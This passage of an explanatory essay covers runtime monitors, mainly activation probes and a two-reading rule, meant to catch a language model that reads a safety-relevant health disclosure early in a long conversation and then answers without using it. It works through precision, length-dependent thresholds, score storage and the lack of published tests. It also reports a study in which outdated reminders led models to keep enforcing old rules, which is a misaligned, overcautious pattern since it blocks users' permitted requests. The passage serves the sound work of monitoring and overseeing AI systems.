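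The two-reading rule has the same problem, even though it is meant to ignore conversations without a disclosure, because the early probe can fire in them by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations contain a disclosure, including the 100 failures, and the early probe detects all of them. If the second reading wrongly flags 1% of the 900 successes, it adds only 9 false alarms. But if the early probe also fires in 1% of the 99,000 conversations without a disclosure, it adds another 990, which again brings the total to 999. The second reading can't correct the early probe's mistakes. These users have no kidney disease, so the reading at the decision point is negative, and the rule counts each mistake as a propagation failure.

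Most of the effort should therefore go into making the early probe more precise, for example by having a second model check each alarm. The probe records where it fired, so the second model needs to read only the flagged passage, the user's question and the reply, which may be a few hundred tokens instead of 80,000. If it confirms 95% of the real failures and rejects 95% of the false alarms, about 86 correct alarms and 50 false ones remain, and precision rises from 8% to 63%. The check would run on about 1% of conversations, whereas having a comparably capable model read every conversation in full could double the cost of the service.

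The check also processes the disclosure and the question together, so it can detect a danger that neither contains alone. In the steak-and-kidney-pie conversation, it would find a recipe and cancel the alarm.

### Thresholds, storage and access

A threshold that works for short conversations can fail for long ones. Suppose the probe's constant is −2 and the kidney disclosure adds 4 to the decision-point probe's score when it is 1,000 tokens back, giving a probability of 88%. If this contribution shrank as fast as the prompt offset in Xiang's measurements, it would be about 0.3 at 80,000 tokens, and the probability would be about 15%. That is below a threshold of $\tau_d = 0.3$, so the rule would raise an alarm in every conversation of that length, even when the model gave the warning.

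An investigator can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths, based on conversations in which the model did use the disclosure. This takes a lot of data. With 1,000 such conversations in a range, a threshold meant to flag 1% of them depends on the 10 lowest scores, so the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.8% by chance.

The early threshold has the opposite problem, because a longer conversation gives the probe more chances to fire by mistake. In the Gemini tests, false alarms on ordinary traffic rose from 0.3% for short inputs to 7.8% for long ones when the probe used the highest-scoring token. With rolling means, they rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%.

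Saving the early readings takes little space if the monitor keeps only scores. For a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, storing one layer's activations for 80,000 tokens takes about 650 megabytes, while storing the highest score for each feature and its position takes a few bytes per feature. But with only the scores saved, applying a new probe later requires running the conversation through the model again.

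A saved score also outlasts the text it came from. If compaction drops the kidney disclosure from the conversation, or the cache evicts it, the monitor still has a record that the model read it. But that record can become outdated. If the user later explains that the test result belonged to a relative, the monitor would raise alarms about an illness the user doesn't have, much as outdated reminders made models enforce old rules in Zhu and Yuan's study. The score is also health information, so the operator has to protect it like any other medical record.

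Probes and attention monitors need access to a model's internals while it runs. The model's developer has that access, as does anyone running an open-weight model, but a company that uses a commercial model over the internet usually receives only text. The company can approximate the two-reading rule by having a second model list disclosures and rules as they appear, then check each reply against the list for broken prohibitions and missing requirements. This check can catch an unsafe reply, but it can't show whether the model never read a disclosure or read it and gave other information more weight.

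### Whether anyone has tested such a monitor

No one appears to have published a test of a runtime monitor on this exact failure, in which a model registers safety-relevant information early in a long input and then decides without using it. The Gemini probes are designed to detect requests that are harmful regardless of where they appear, and LEMON is designed to detect unsupported statements and successful attacks. Some of the instruction failures that Checkervarty studied are closer to this failure, since the reply contradicts or departs from a document in the input, but those inputs are short.

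Yin and colleagues measured the gap between a model's refusal score during its reasoning and its score just before its answer, which is the nearest thing to a two-reading comparison. They used the gap to choose training examples after the fact. Nobody seems to have used it as an alarm in a running system, and it measures a change over the model's reasoning, not over a long input.

A direct test would need long conversations with a known disclosure, their hay-fever versions as controls, and enough cases of both failure and success. If the model naturally failed in one conversation per 1,000, collecting 100 failures would take about 100,000 conversations. Even then, a measured detection rate of 90% would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. Researchers would probably have to construct conversations that make the model fail more often, but those failures might differ from natural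 ones.

The most useful comparison would allow four monitors the same number of alarms and count the failures each one catches. The monitors would be the early reading alone, the two-reading rule, a check of the reply, and a second model that reads the flagged passage together with the question. If the early reading alone caught as many failures as the two-reading rule, there would be no practical reason to measure the decision point.
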